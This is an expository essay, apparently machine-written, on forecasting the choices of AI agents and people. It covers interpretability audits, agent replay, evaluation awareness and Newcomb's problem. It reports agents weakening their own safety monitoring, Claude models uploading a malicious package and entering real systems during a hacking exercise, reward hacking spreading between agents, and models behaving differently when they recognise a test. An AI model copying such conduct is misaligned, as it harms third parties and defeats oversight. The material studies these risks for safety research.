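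Tools that read or changed activations did worse than that, but sometimes better than chat alone. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents about it and had received the milder training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Steering toward honesty reduced the overall rate to 22.3%. Some tools revealed useful evidence that the investigator ignored or misread, so the investigator may be responsible for part of the shortfall.

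Results also depend on the behavior being audited. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases in a medical setting. All three internal tools helped uncover racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a clearer success, in which their verbal descriptions helped auditing agents find why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, even without access to its training data.

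Comparing tools is difficult partly because a model may reveal its rule when asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it. A predictor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and then forecast the model's decisions on new cases.

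| Extra information | No explanation training | Truthful models | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing (attribution graphs) | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

A gradient measures how much the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" would change if an input changed slightly. Relevance patching, a refined version of a gradient, was the best internal tool, though a truthful model's own explanation was better. Zhong and colleagues found that whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2% for the sparse autoencoder and other non-gradient readouts they analyzed. Those readouts mostly showed that the model had registered a fact,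 such as the car's color, not whether it affected the decision.

They also prove a limit on how much any tool can improve prediction accuracy. If *I* is the information, in natural units (nats), that the tool's output adds about the model's next answer beyond what the predictor already has, the best possible accuracy can rise by at most √(*I*/2). For example, a tool that adds 0.005 nats can improve accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

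All these behaviors were planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviors that arose by themselves. When asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 answers. When the team renamed the inputs to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently misled the model into assuming what the code did.

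The team collected many such edits and had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether each would change the behavior. They gave it the original conversation and, in some versions of the test, access to a sparse autoencoder, verbal descriptions like Anthropic's, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three improved its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never a causal link between them. The verbal descriptions included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is why the tools do better on planted behaviors. Narrow training leaves easily noticed traces in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt, whereas a natural behavior may depend only on how the model uses something already visible in the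 prompt.

They tested only methods that read the model and excluded steering, because changing the model and watching the result is close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast. Their finding also concerns general-purpose tools, and a probe fitted to one particular choice can still predict that choice better than the text does, as Mendi and Bent's did just before the model's decision to speak.

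The models also did not seem to have special information about themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change their own behavior and each other's. With the same training data, each model predicted the other's behavior as accurately as the other model predicted its own.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Better tools may help, but some questions about a network are hard for any tool. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study the search for circuits, small groups of neurons that produce a behavior. A circuit *C* is sufficient for an input *x* if it gives the same output as the whole network *M* after someone removes every other neuron:

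*C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*).

Checking one circuit takes a single run. Finding one with at most 50 neurons is much harder, because even a network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible subsets. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. A fast method that always solved it would also solve many other hard problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if a circuit close to the smallest size is acceptable.

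Someone predicting a network's choices usually wants a stronger result, a circuit that matches the network on every possible input. Finding one belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is even harder, since just checking a proposed circuit may require searching all the inputs for a mismatch. A circuit can therefore pass all of a developer's tests and still not match the network on a later prompt.

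Less ambitious searches are easy. One is to find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, much like measuring a tuning curve. Another is to find a sufficient circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it, even if many of its other neurons are unnecessary. Suppose a researcher removes neurons one by one in a fixed order. If the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, removing a single neuron must at some point change the output from right to wrong. By testing the midpoint and repeatedly halving the range, the researcher can find such a neuron among a million in about 20 tests.

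The proofs cover the worst case for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of most language models. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) reaches a similar result for understanding the circuits behind cognition. Even if researchers overcame the practical obstacles and had complete recordings of a brain or a model, the search would still be hard.

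### When a prediction needs an explanation

A developer can predict an agent's order by running a copy with the agent's exact context, but may still be unable to say why the agent acted as it did. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

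An explanation becomes useful when the developer can't run every case of interest. Suppose supplier quotes vary in ten ways, with five possibilities for each. That makes 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, quotes, and testing them all at a dollar per run would cost almost $10 million. If the developer knows that the agent buys the cheaper paper unless delivery takes more than a week, they can predict the order from each quote's price and delivery time at almost no cost.

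Using a probe can also take less compute than finishing a run. But the developer usually has to know what the probe detects, and how that affects the order, to trust it on unfamiliar quotes.

Researchers can find such an explanation without looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues found theirs for Gemma by editing prompts and counting errors, and each investigation typically cost $1 to $2. The explanation also applied to other names. "Upper" and "lower" caused the error too, while "multiplier" and "offset" mostly prevented it.

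The developer can test the rule about price and delivery the same way, by running the agent on a few hundred varied quotes, including some with terms the rule doesn't mention, such as a refund offer.

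## What the weights leave out: future inputs, tools and surroundings

The few hundred quotes in such a test are guesses about what suppliers will offer. The quote that decides the next order may not exist yet when the developer makes a prediction, and nothing in the agent's weights or activations can reveal it.

Let *s* be the chooser's complete state at the moment of prediction, and let *x* be everything that reaches the chooser between then and the choice. Leaving randomness aside, the choice is

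*y* = *F*(*s*, *x*).

Suppose the developer knows for certain that the agent will buy from supplier A unless supplier B cuts its price first. If B does this on 20% of mornings, the developer does best by predicting A every morning, and will be right 80% of the time. The developer might improve on that by asking B about its pricing plans, but not by using a better probe.

Brain recordings have the same limit. A perfect recording of the woman in the scanner wouldn't reveal that her screen was about to fail and startle her into pressing a button. This problem is small in button-press experiments because people watch a dull stream of letters in a closed room, and researchers predict only seconds ahead. It can be larger for an AI agent, which may work for hours and read dozens of pages that other people can change.

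### The agent loop

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent's work as a series of rounds. Before round *r*, the agent's state is

*S*ᵣ = (*G*, *C*ᵣ, *M*ᵣ, *T*ᵣ, *E*ᵣ),

where *G* is the user's goal, *C*ᵣ the conversation so far, *M*ᵣ any stored or retrieved notes, *T*ᵣ the available tools, and *E*ᵣ the surroundings, such as web pages, databases and the time of day. The model sees only the parts of this that its software puts into the context. Each round has four steps:

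1. The model writes an output, *Y*ᵣ, which depends on the context, the weights and the random draws.
2. Software turns the output into an action, *A*ᵣ = Parse(*Y*ᵣ), such as opening a page.
3. The surroundings return an observation, *O*ᵣ = Env(*A*ᵣ, *E*ᵣ), such as the text of that page.
4. Software combines all of this into a new state, *S*ᵣ₊₁ = Update(*S*ᵣ, *Y*ᵣ, *A*ᵣ, *O*ᵣ).

The model's weights enter only the first step. The developer usually writes the software for the second and fourth, but the third may depend on a supplier's website. Hydari and Iqbal list six layers at which two runs can start to differ, and each needs something different for a replay:

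| Layer | Example for the paper-buying agent | What a replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing tokens | The draw favors a different supplier's name | The same seed and sampling settings |
| The model's arithmetic | Rounding breaks a near-tie differently | The same chips, software and batching |
| Building the context | The software retrieves a different note about past orders | The saved context, notes and list of tools |
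| Reading the output | The software rejects a badly formed order and asks again | The same software version, rules and timing |
| Tools and surroundings | A supplier's page shows a new price | Recorded results or a snapshot of the surroundings |
| The wider business process | A late order goes to a different manager for approval | A record of the whole process, since no single setting controls it |

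Two copies of an agent can act differently because of their surroundings alone. Suppose a developer starts both with the same weights, instructions, seed and arithmetic, one at 9:00 and the other at 9:10, and Supplier B changes its page at 9:05.

| Round | Copy started at 9:00 | Copy started at 9:10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens A's page and finds paper at $42 a box | Opens A's page and finds paper at $42 a box |
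| 2 | Opens B's page and finds paper at $44 | Opens B's page and finds paper at $40 for orders of 20 boxes or more |
| 3 | Orders 5 boxes from A | Checks how much storage space the office has |
| 4 | Has already finished | Orders 20 boxes from B |

The copies write the same tokens until B's page loads. After that their contexts differ, so the model computes different probabilities and the same seed no longer produces the same tokens, even though the two copies' weights are identical.

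### Replaying the past and forecasting the future

The developer can make the second copy repeat the first one's order by giving it the page that the first one saw. If the developer logged everything, this replay can be exact even if the web has since changed. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the context, output, action and tool result of every round, along with any retries and actions that safety rules blocked. The final order alone usually doesn't show where two runs began to differ.

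Recorded results are no longer enough when the developer changes something. If an edited instruction leads the agent to open a third supplier's page, which the original run never visited, the log won't contain that page. A snapshot of all three suppliers' websites would supply it, but only if the page was saved. Otherwise, someone has to make up a plausible result.

Forecasting is harder, because the developer has to guess the inputs from the start. The probability of a choice is

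*P*(*y*) = Σₓ *P*(*x*) · *P*(*y* | *s*, *x*),

where the sum runs over all the inputs that might arrive. Reruns can estimate the second factor as closely as the developer can afford. The first factor is a fact about suppliers, users and websites, and running the agent more often does nothing to improve it.

One way to guess future inputs is to use past ones. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced "production evaluations", which give a new model real users' past conversations. Williams and colleagues extended this into the method described earlier, in which an unreleased model writes the next reply in past conversations with an older model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company has started using the method in safety reviews before release.

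The method did better than one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Predictions from past conversations got the direction right in 12 of these cases, while predictions from the difficult prompts got it right in 7, which is about chance. Difficult prompts can show how a model responds to hard cases, but they contain little information about how often users present such cases.

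The reruns on GPT-5.4's own conversations showed that the largest errors came mostly from the test setup, not from using old conversations to predict new ones. The old conversations were a fairly good substitute, at least over the few months between these models.

Inputs can change while the weights stay the same. For the typical type of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's release than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during those weeks, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of this variation.

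Agents are harder to test this way because their inputs include the results of their own actions. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 records of coding agents that OpenAI employees had used. The simulating model could consult the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a database of earlier tool results, and it had read-only access to network services.

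A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a realistic simulation can still be wrong, as when a simulated page from supplier B looks genuine and shows last week's price. Such an error matters little to a developer who wants to know how often agents misbehave over thousands of runs, but it can make a prediction of today's order wrong.

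Outsiders have to estimate future inputs from older data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 public conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing their chats. The predicted rates of misbehavior were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehavior related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the others. Short chats from 2023 contain few situations where a model could misbehave in these ways.

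Training a second model to make the forecasts could reduce the number of reruns. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a forecaster that reads one record of a model's reasoning and estimates, for example, how consistent the model's answer would be across reruns. This takes a single pass instead of many long runs. But the forecaster learns from related runs that the researchers chose, so they still have to decide which inputs to ask about.

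### Models that recognize a test

An invented input can also mislead a predictor if the model recognizes it as invented and responds differently than it would to a real one. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys evidence that leading models detect tests and behave differently in them. OpenAI says this awareness has already affected the results of some behavioral tests.

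A model's probabilities depend only on its weights and context, so an exact copy that receives the same tokens as the original must compute the same probabilities, whether or not the order for printer paper is real. Any sign of a test in the context will affect both in the same way. But an imitation of the context may contain a clue that the real one lacks, such as a supplier called "Example Paper Ltd.", and that clue may change the copy's probabilities.

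Williams and colleagues measured how common such clues are by having GPT-5.2 sort records of its own behavior into real use and tests. It labeled as tests 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of conversations in which the model had written a new reply to a real user's message. For traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

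A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the team also searched the models' reasoning for remarks that someone might be checking or grading them. The problem was serious in tests for cheating, where such remarks appeared in 76% of runs. It was minor in one set of technical questions, at 0.84%, and in simulated conversations, at 0.076%, compared with 0.12% in real conversations.

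Access to activations helps somewhat. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* describes probes that distinguish test prompts from real ones using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. As with tool calls, a probe may be detecting the wording of the prompt, and its success doesn't show that the model acts on the difference. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tests more directly whether activations can reveal how a model behaves in real use. Researchers trained a model to add certain labels to its code only during tests, then steered its activations so that it wrote code in a test as it would in real use. They could check the result because they had trained in the real behavior. A developer who steers an ordinary model can't check it this way, and the steered model is no longer an exact copy of the original.

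The woman in the scanner also knows that she is taking part in an experiment. Researchers can't repeat the same moment with a second version of her who doesn't know this.

### Tests that were connected to the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Their task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. These incidents complicate the common worry that a model will behave well in a test and badly outside it.

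In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. Nobody could have predicted from the model's weights that it would be connected to the real internet, because the connection resulted from a mistake in the test's network.

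Anthropic reran the model from points in the middle of the record and edited what it had just seen. In one experiment, which started when the model was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, with or without those signs. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to put it.

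The timing of an input also mattered. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of runs when it was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. In reruns, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. A record showing that the business had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A banner forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading of pages. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Someone who knew only that warnings help could not have predicted which kind would work on each model.

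A third model, used only inside Anthropic, stopped its attack when it recognized a real company's name. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anyone who knew the exact probabilities would have wrongly predicted that the model would continue for at least ten more actions.

These reruns began with the real record, so the model started with the same evidence as in the incident. Once it took a new action, another Claude model had to make up the result, so the rest of the rerun was simulated. Anthropic also built fully simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

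It is hard to say what those percentages predict, because the program that ran the exercises was actively trying to provoke bad behavior and nobody knows how often similar situations arise in ordinary use. In every run with severe harm, the model had also written, correctly, that at least some of what it faced was fake. If a model acts recklessly only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, it might behave well outside one, and the test would overstate the danger. But Mythos 5 made the same judgment on the real internet and was wrong. Anthropic had no warning from its pre-release tests, partly because none had combined mixed evidence about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

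### The influence of other agents

An agent's surroundings increasingly include other agents, whose work becomes part of its context. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on gpt-5.6-luna, to test how this affects cheating.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code contained a wrong answer, so correct code failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code return the wrong answer to pass the test.

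All the agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating. Only 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

One sentence could greatly change how often agents cheated. Vaid told 68 single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of them cheated, though they had been shown no cheat. Of 68 agents that had an empty team record and were not given that sentence, 4 cheated.

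Vaid found evidence that an accepted cheat works both as permission and as a demonstration of how to pass the faulty test. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. The code was identical, which suggests that permission matters, but most agents still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

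Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the influence therefore came from the earlier conversation, which a developer can save, and little of it passed into the notes.

The weights still determine how a model responds to what other agents have done. In a separate experiment, agents running on gpt-5.6-luna cheated 44% of the time when the record held no accepted cheat and 96% of the time when it held one. The same change raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Claude model, and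 cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have predicted a rate of 7% and been badly wrong about a team. If a share *q* of the agents see an accepted cheat, the figures from the team experiment give an overall rate of about

0.94*q* + 0.04(1 − *q*),

which is 13% when *q* is one-tenth and 49% when it is half. And *q* depends on what the agents themselves do. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating in the first round, there is a 69% chance that at least one does, and the others may see the result in the second round. Testing one agent more thoroughly wouldn't reveal this. The developer would have to run the team together.

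Vaid did this with networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first programming problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. This comparison is less reliable than the others because Vaid chose the position of only one cheater in each network, but it fits the experiments with planted records. On a second programming problem, also with a planted cheater, none of the 3,055 agents copied the cheat.

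## What full access changes in Newcomb's problem

A prediction can affect the situation the chooser faces. In Newcomb's problem, Box B holds $1 million only if the predictor expected the player to leave the $1,000 in Box A.

Newcomb's problem needs a predictor only slightly better than chance. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, whichever way the player chooses, players who take only Box B win *a* × $1,000,000 on average, and those who take both boxes win (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-box players do better once *a* exceeds 50.05%. With a scanner that is right 60% of the time, they would average $600,000 and two-box players $401,000. Full access to the chooser can make predictions more accurate, but it matters more because it changes what connects the prediction to the choice.

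### Three theories of choice

Nozick's 1969 paper presented the puzzle as a conflict between two sensible rules. One is to choose the act with the highest expected payoff. The other is never to choose an act if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three theories that resolve the conflict differently. Drawing on work by Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978), they express all three with one formula for the value of an act *d*:

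*V*(*d*) = Σₒ *P*(*d* → *o*) · *U*(*o*),

where *U*(*o*) is how good outcome *o* is, and *P*(*d* → *o*) is its probability if we suppose that the player does *d*. The theories disagree about what else to change when supposing an act.

Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what Box B contains. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, learning that you took only Box B makes it 99% likely that Box B is full. The expected value is then $990,000 for taking only Box B and $11,000 for taking both boxes.

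In causal decision theory, the player compares options by varying only the act and what it causes. The player can no longer affect the probability that box B is full, so taking both boxes always comes out $1,000 ahead.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory treats the choice as the output of a mathematical function. If we suppose a different output, we must suppose it for everything that computes the function, including an accurate model of the player. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so this theory also recommends taking one box.

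Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about an imaginary case in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, because abstaining doesn't remove the lesion. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational person can't consistently take one box and smoke. In both cases, something beyond the person's control determines whether they get a large benefit, and they then decide whether to take a small one. Defenders of causal decision theory conclude that taking one box is as irrational as abstaining, and that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people.

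Yudkowsky and Soares reply by asking which binding promises a follower of causal decision theory would make. Before the prediction, such a person would promise to take one box, because the promise causes the predictor to fill that box. The same person would refuse to promise not to smoke, because that promise wouldn't affect the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the cases differ because the predictor has a model of the player's reasoning and the lesion doesn't. Functional decision theory therefore recommends both taking one box and smoking. Nobody has a general method for working out what depends on the output of a decision function, which Yudkowsky and Soares call perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

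### A brain decoder, a probe and an exact copy

Suppose the woman in the scanner plays for the money, and a decoder predicts her choice from her brain activity several seconds before she makes it. The prediction determines what goes in Box B. An earlier state of her brain, such as a habit of playing safe, affects both the scanner's signal and her choice, so the prediction and the choice share a cause, as cancer and smoking do in the lesion case. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because nothing she does now can alter the recording. Functional decision theory also recommends this if the habit would have produced the same signal whatever she concluded about the boxes. The clearest case is a scan taken before she heard the rules.

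Evidential decision theory at first recommends one box, because taking it is evidence that the scanner detected a habit of choosing one box. But she may be able to feel that habit herself. Once she knows how strongly she leans toward one box, her final choice may give her no further evidence about what the scanner detected. If so, the theory recommends taking both boxes for the extra $1,000. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defense, and Yudkowsky and Soares trace it to Ellery Eells.

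A probe on an AI agent reads the agent's activations while it is still working toward a choice. Causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes once the probe has taken its reading. Reasoning the agent does before then can affect the activations and therefore the money, so the theory gives different advice about that reasoning. In a comment on a blog post about the puzzle, the economist Robin Hanson makes the general point that you are better off being someone who will take one box just before the predictor collects its last data, and better off taking both afterwards. An agent that plans to switch after the reading gains nothing if the probe can detect the plan.

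What evidential decision theory recommends depends on what the agent knows about itself. A probe that reads the end of the prompt gives the same prediction in every rerun, regardless of the later random draws. If the agent knows that it takes one box in 60% of reruns, its choice in this run gives it no further evidence about Box B, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. An agent that doesn't know its own tendency can still learn about it from the choice, and so has a reason to take one box.

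Functional decision theory's recommendation depends on whether the probe detects the agent's reasoning about the boxes or only the wording of the prompt. If it detects only the wording, the prediction would have been the same even if the agent had reached the opposite conclusion, so the agent should take both boxes. If it detects a step that the reasoning depends on, there is a case for taking only one. Most real probes probably detect some of each, and the theory gives no clear answer without a method for working out how the prediction depends on the reasoning.

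An exact copy removes this ambiguity. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's weights beforehand with the same context, seed and arithmetic, and fills Box B if the copy takes one box. The two choices match because the same computation happens twice. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box, because the computation can't output one box for the copy and two for the original. Evidential decision theory also recommends one box, and the tickle defense no longer supports taking two. Even an agent that knew its exact probability of taking one box would learn about Box B from its actual choice, because the copy used the same random draws. Causal decision theory, in its usual form, still recommends taking both boxes, because the copy has already finished running.

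If the copy runs with a different seed, it shares the agent's tendency to take one box but may choose differently. Newcomb's rule against coin flips exists to stop players from exploiting this kind of chance, but Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a blog post from 2006, shows that the puzzle doesn't need it. Let the player take one box with probability *p*, and let the predictor fill Box B with the same probability, independently. The player's average winnings are

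1,000,000*p*² + 1,001,000*p*(1 − *p*) + 1,000(1 − *p*)² = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*).

This is largest when *p* is 1, so a player who could set *p* in advance would do best to take one box every time.

| Predictor | What links prediction and choice | Causal theory | Evidential theory | Functional theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain decoder reading a correlate | An earlier brain state affects both | Two boxes | One, unless the player can already feel the leaning | Two |
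| Probe on a model | The probe reads an early stage of the agent's computation | Two | One, unless the agent knows its own odds | Depends on what the probe detects |
| Exact copy, same seed | The same computation happens twice | Two, unless the chooser might be the copy | One | One |

### When the chooser might be the copy

Aaronson's post is mainly about the exception for causal decision theory. Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. On this definition, a perfect predictor must contain another instance of you. If that instance has the same thoughts in front of the same two boxes, you can't tell whether you are the original or the simulation, even by pinching yourself, because the simulated player does and feels the same.

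This gives a causal reason to take one box. If you are the copy, your choice comes before the predictor fills Box B and determines what goes into it. Let *q* be the probability that you are the copy, and suppose you care only about how much the original wins. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one changes the original's expected winnings by

*q* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *q*) × $1,000.

The first term is what you cause if you are the copy, and the second is what you give up if you are the original. If both possibilities seem equally likely, taking one box is worth $499,500 more. It is worth more whenever *q* is above 1 in 1,001, so the exact value of *q* hardly matters. The argument doesn't require backward causation or a new theory of choice.

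This argument works only if the copy and the original have the same evidence. Suppose the real agent's context includes an order number that the predictor left out of the copy's. An agent that knows this can tell that it is the original, so *q* falls to zero and causal decision theory again recommends both boxes. The predictor may also be wrong, since the copy ran on different text. A reliable predictor therefore has a reason to give the copy evidence that makes it indistinguishable from the original, but this can be difficult. One commenter on Aaronson's post argued that even a cloned player would receive different input from its environment, and Aaronson replied that the predictor would have to simulate the player's whole environment too.

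The copy must also care about the original's winnings. If it values only money that it receives itself, it has no reason to fill a box for someone else, and the possibility that it is the original favors taking both boxes. Aaronson replies that the simulated player's goal is, by assumption, to maximize what the real one earns. People might reasonably reject that assumption, since a copy of you that is about to be switched off may have other concerns. But with *q* at one-half, the copy needs to value a dollar for the original only a thousandth as much as the original values a dollar for itself. The assumption is more natural for an AI agent instructed to win as much as possible for an office, because the copy and the original have the same instructions and the same office.

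The weakest step is the claim that a good predictor must contain a copy of the player. A commenter called Wolfgang objected that predicting one choice may require simulating only a small part of a brain. Aaronson replied that a player can base the choice on anything. The post gives the example of someone who remembers candy bars hidden under a bed at summer camp, counts the letters in a few words from that memory, gets 27 and takes one box because the number is odd. He concludes that anyone who can reliably predict the choice must be able to predict everything else about that person, a property he calls being "you-complete". Another commenter doubted that people can base a choice on just any detail of their lives. Wolfgang added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, a predictor could check whether the player had read and accepted it.

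These objections hold for most predictors. Neither a decoder that adds up weighted scanner signals nor a linear probe thinks about the boxes, so a player can be sure of not being one. For these predictors *q* is zero, however accurate they are, and Aaronson's argument gives a causal reasoner no reason to take one box. An exact copy of an AI agent is different, because running the copy repeats the whole computation, including any reasoning about whether it is a copy.

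In his 2013 essay on quantum mechanics and free will, Aaronson repeats the point about predicting everything, but treats copyable minds as a source of trouble. If someone built such a predictor, it would become a practical question whether you should expect to "wake up" as its simulation. He suggests that we could avoid such questions if nobody can copy a mind perfectly, but accepts that our discomfort with them isn't evidence that perfect copying is impossible. Language models would still raise these questions, because their developers can copy them as files.

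The argument also applies when Box B is transparent. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the predictor fills Box B only if the player would leave the $1,000 after seeing both boxes full. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking both boxes, since the player already knows that the million is there. Functional decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000, because a player who would take it almost always finds Box B empty. But a predictor that works by copying the player has to show the copy a full box to find out what it would do. A player who sees the million could therefore be the copy, so a causal reasoner who cares about the original's winnings still has a reason to take only Box B.

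### When the chooser knows the prediction

Transparent boxes also reveal the prediction, so a contrary player can take both boxes when Box B is full and only Box B when it is empty. If the predictor has to fill Box B exactly when the player will take it alone, it can't succeed with this player. The rule Yudkowsky and Soares use avoids the problem because it depends only on what the player would do on seeing a full box. The contrary player would take both, so the predictor leaves Box B empty, and the player takes only Box B and gets nothing.

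The neuroscientist Donald MacKay described this difficulty before the transparent-box version of the problem appeared. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he imagines an observer who knows every detail of your brain and its surroundings and tries to predict whether you will have porridge or prunes for breakfast. If your brain follows fixed laws and the observer says nothing, the forecast can be accurate. But if the observer tells you the forecast, hearing it changes your brain, so the forecast is based on a state that no longer exists. The observer can try to correct for this, but telling you the corrected forecast also changes your brain, which requires another correction, and so on without end.

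MacKay's conclusion that nobody can give you an infallible prediction of any voluntary choice is too strong, because correcting a prediction for the effect of announcing it may lead to one that stays correct once announced. With two options, there are four fixed ways to respond to an announcement: always have porridge, always have prunes, do as predicted, or do the opposite. Someone who always has porridge, for example, will still eat it after hearing the prediction "porridge". The observer has no correct prediction to announce only when the person does the opposite.

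Announcing a probability can help with mildly contrary people. If announcing a probability *P* of porridge makes the real probability 1 − *P*, then an announcement of 50% is correct, though useless. But no announcement is correct for someone who always has prunes when the announced probability of porridge is at least 50%, and always has porridge otherwise.

A simple machine can behave like the strictly contrary person. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Told that it will flash green, it flashes red, and the other way round. Suppose that the world is deterministic and that a predictor with complete knowledge has to tell the box its prediction:

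1. The world's starting state and its laws fix both the announcement, *P*, and the light that flashes, *A*.
2. The box receives *P* before it flashes.
3. The box works properly, so *A* is the opposite of *P*.
4. The announcement is correct only if *A* = *P*.
5. No value of *P* satisfies both conditions, so any announcement is wrong.

Ismael points out that more information, time or computing power wouldn't help the predictor, because the box always acts after it receives the prediction. To work out what the box will do, the predictor needs to know the box's input, and that input is the prediction it is trying to make.

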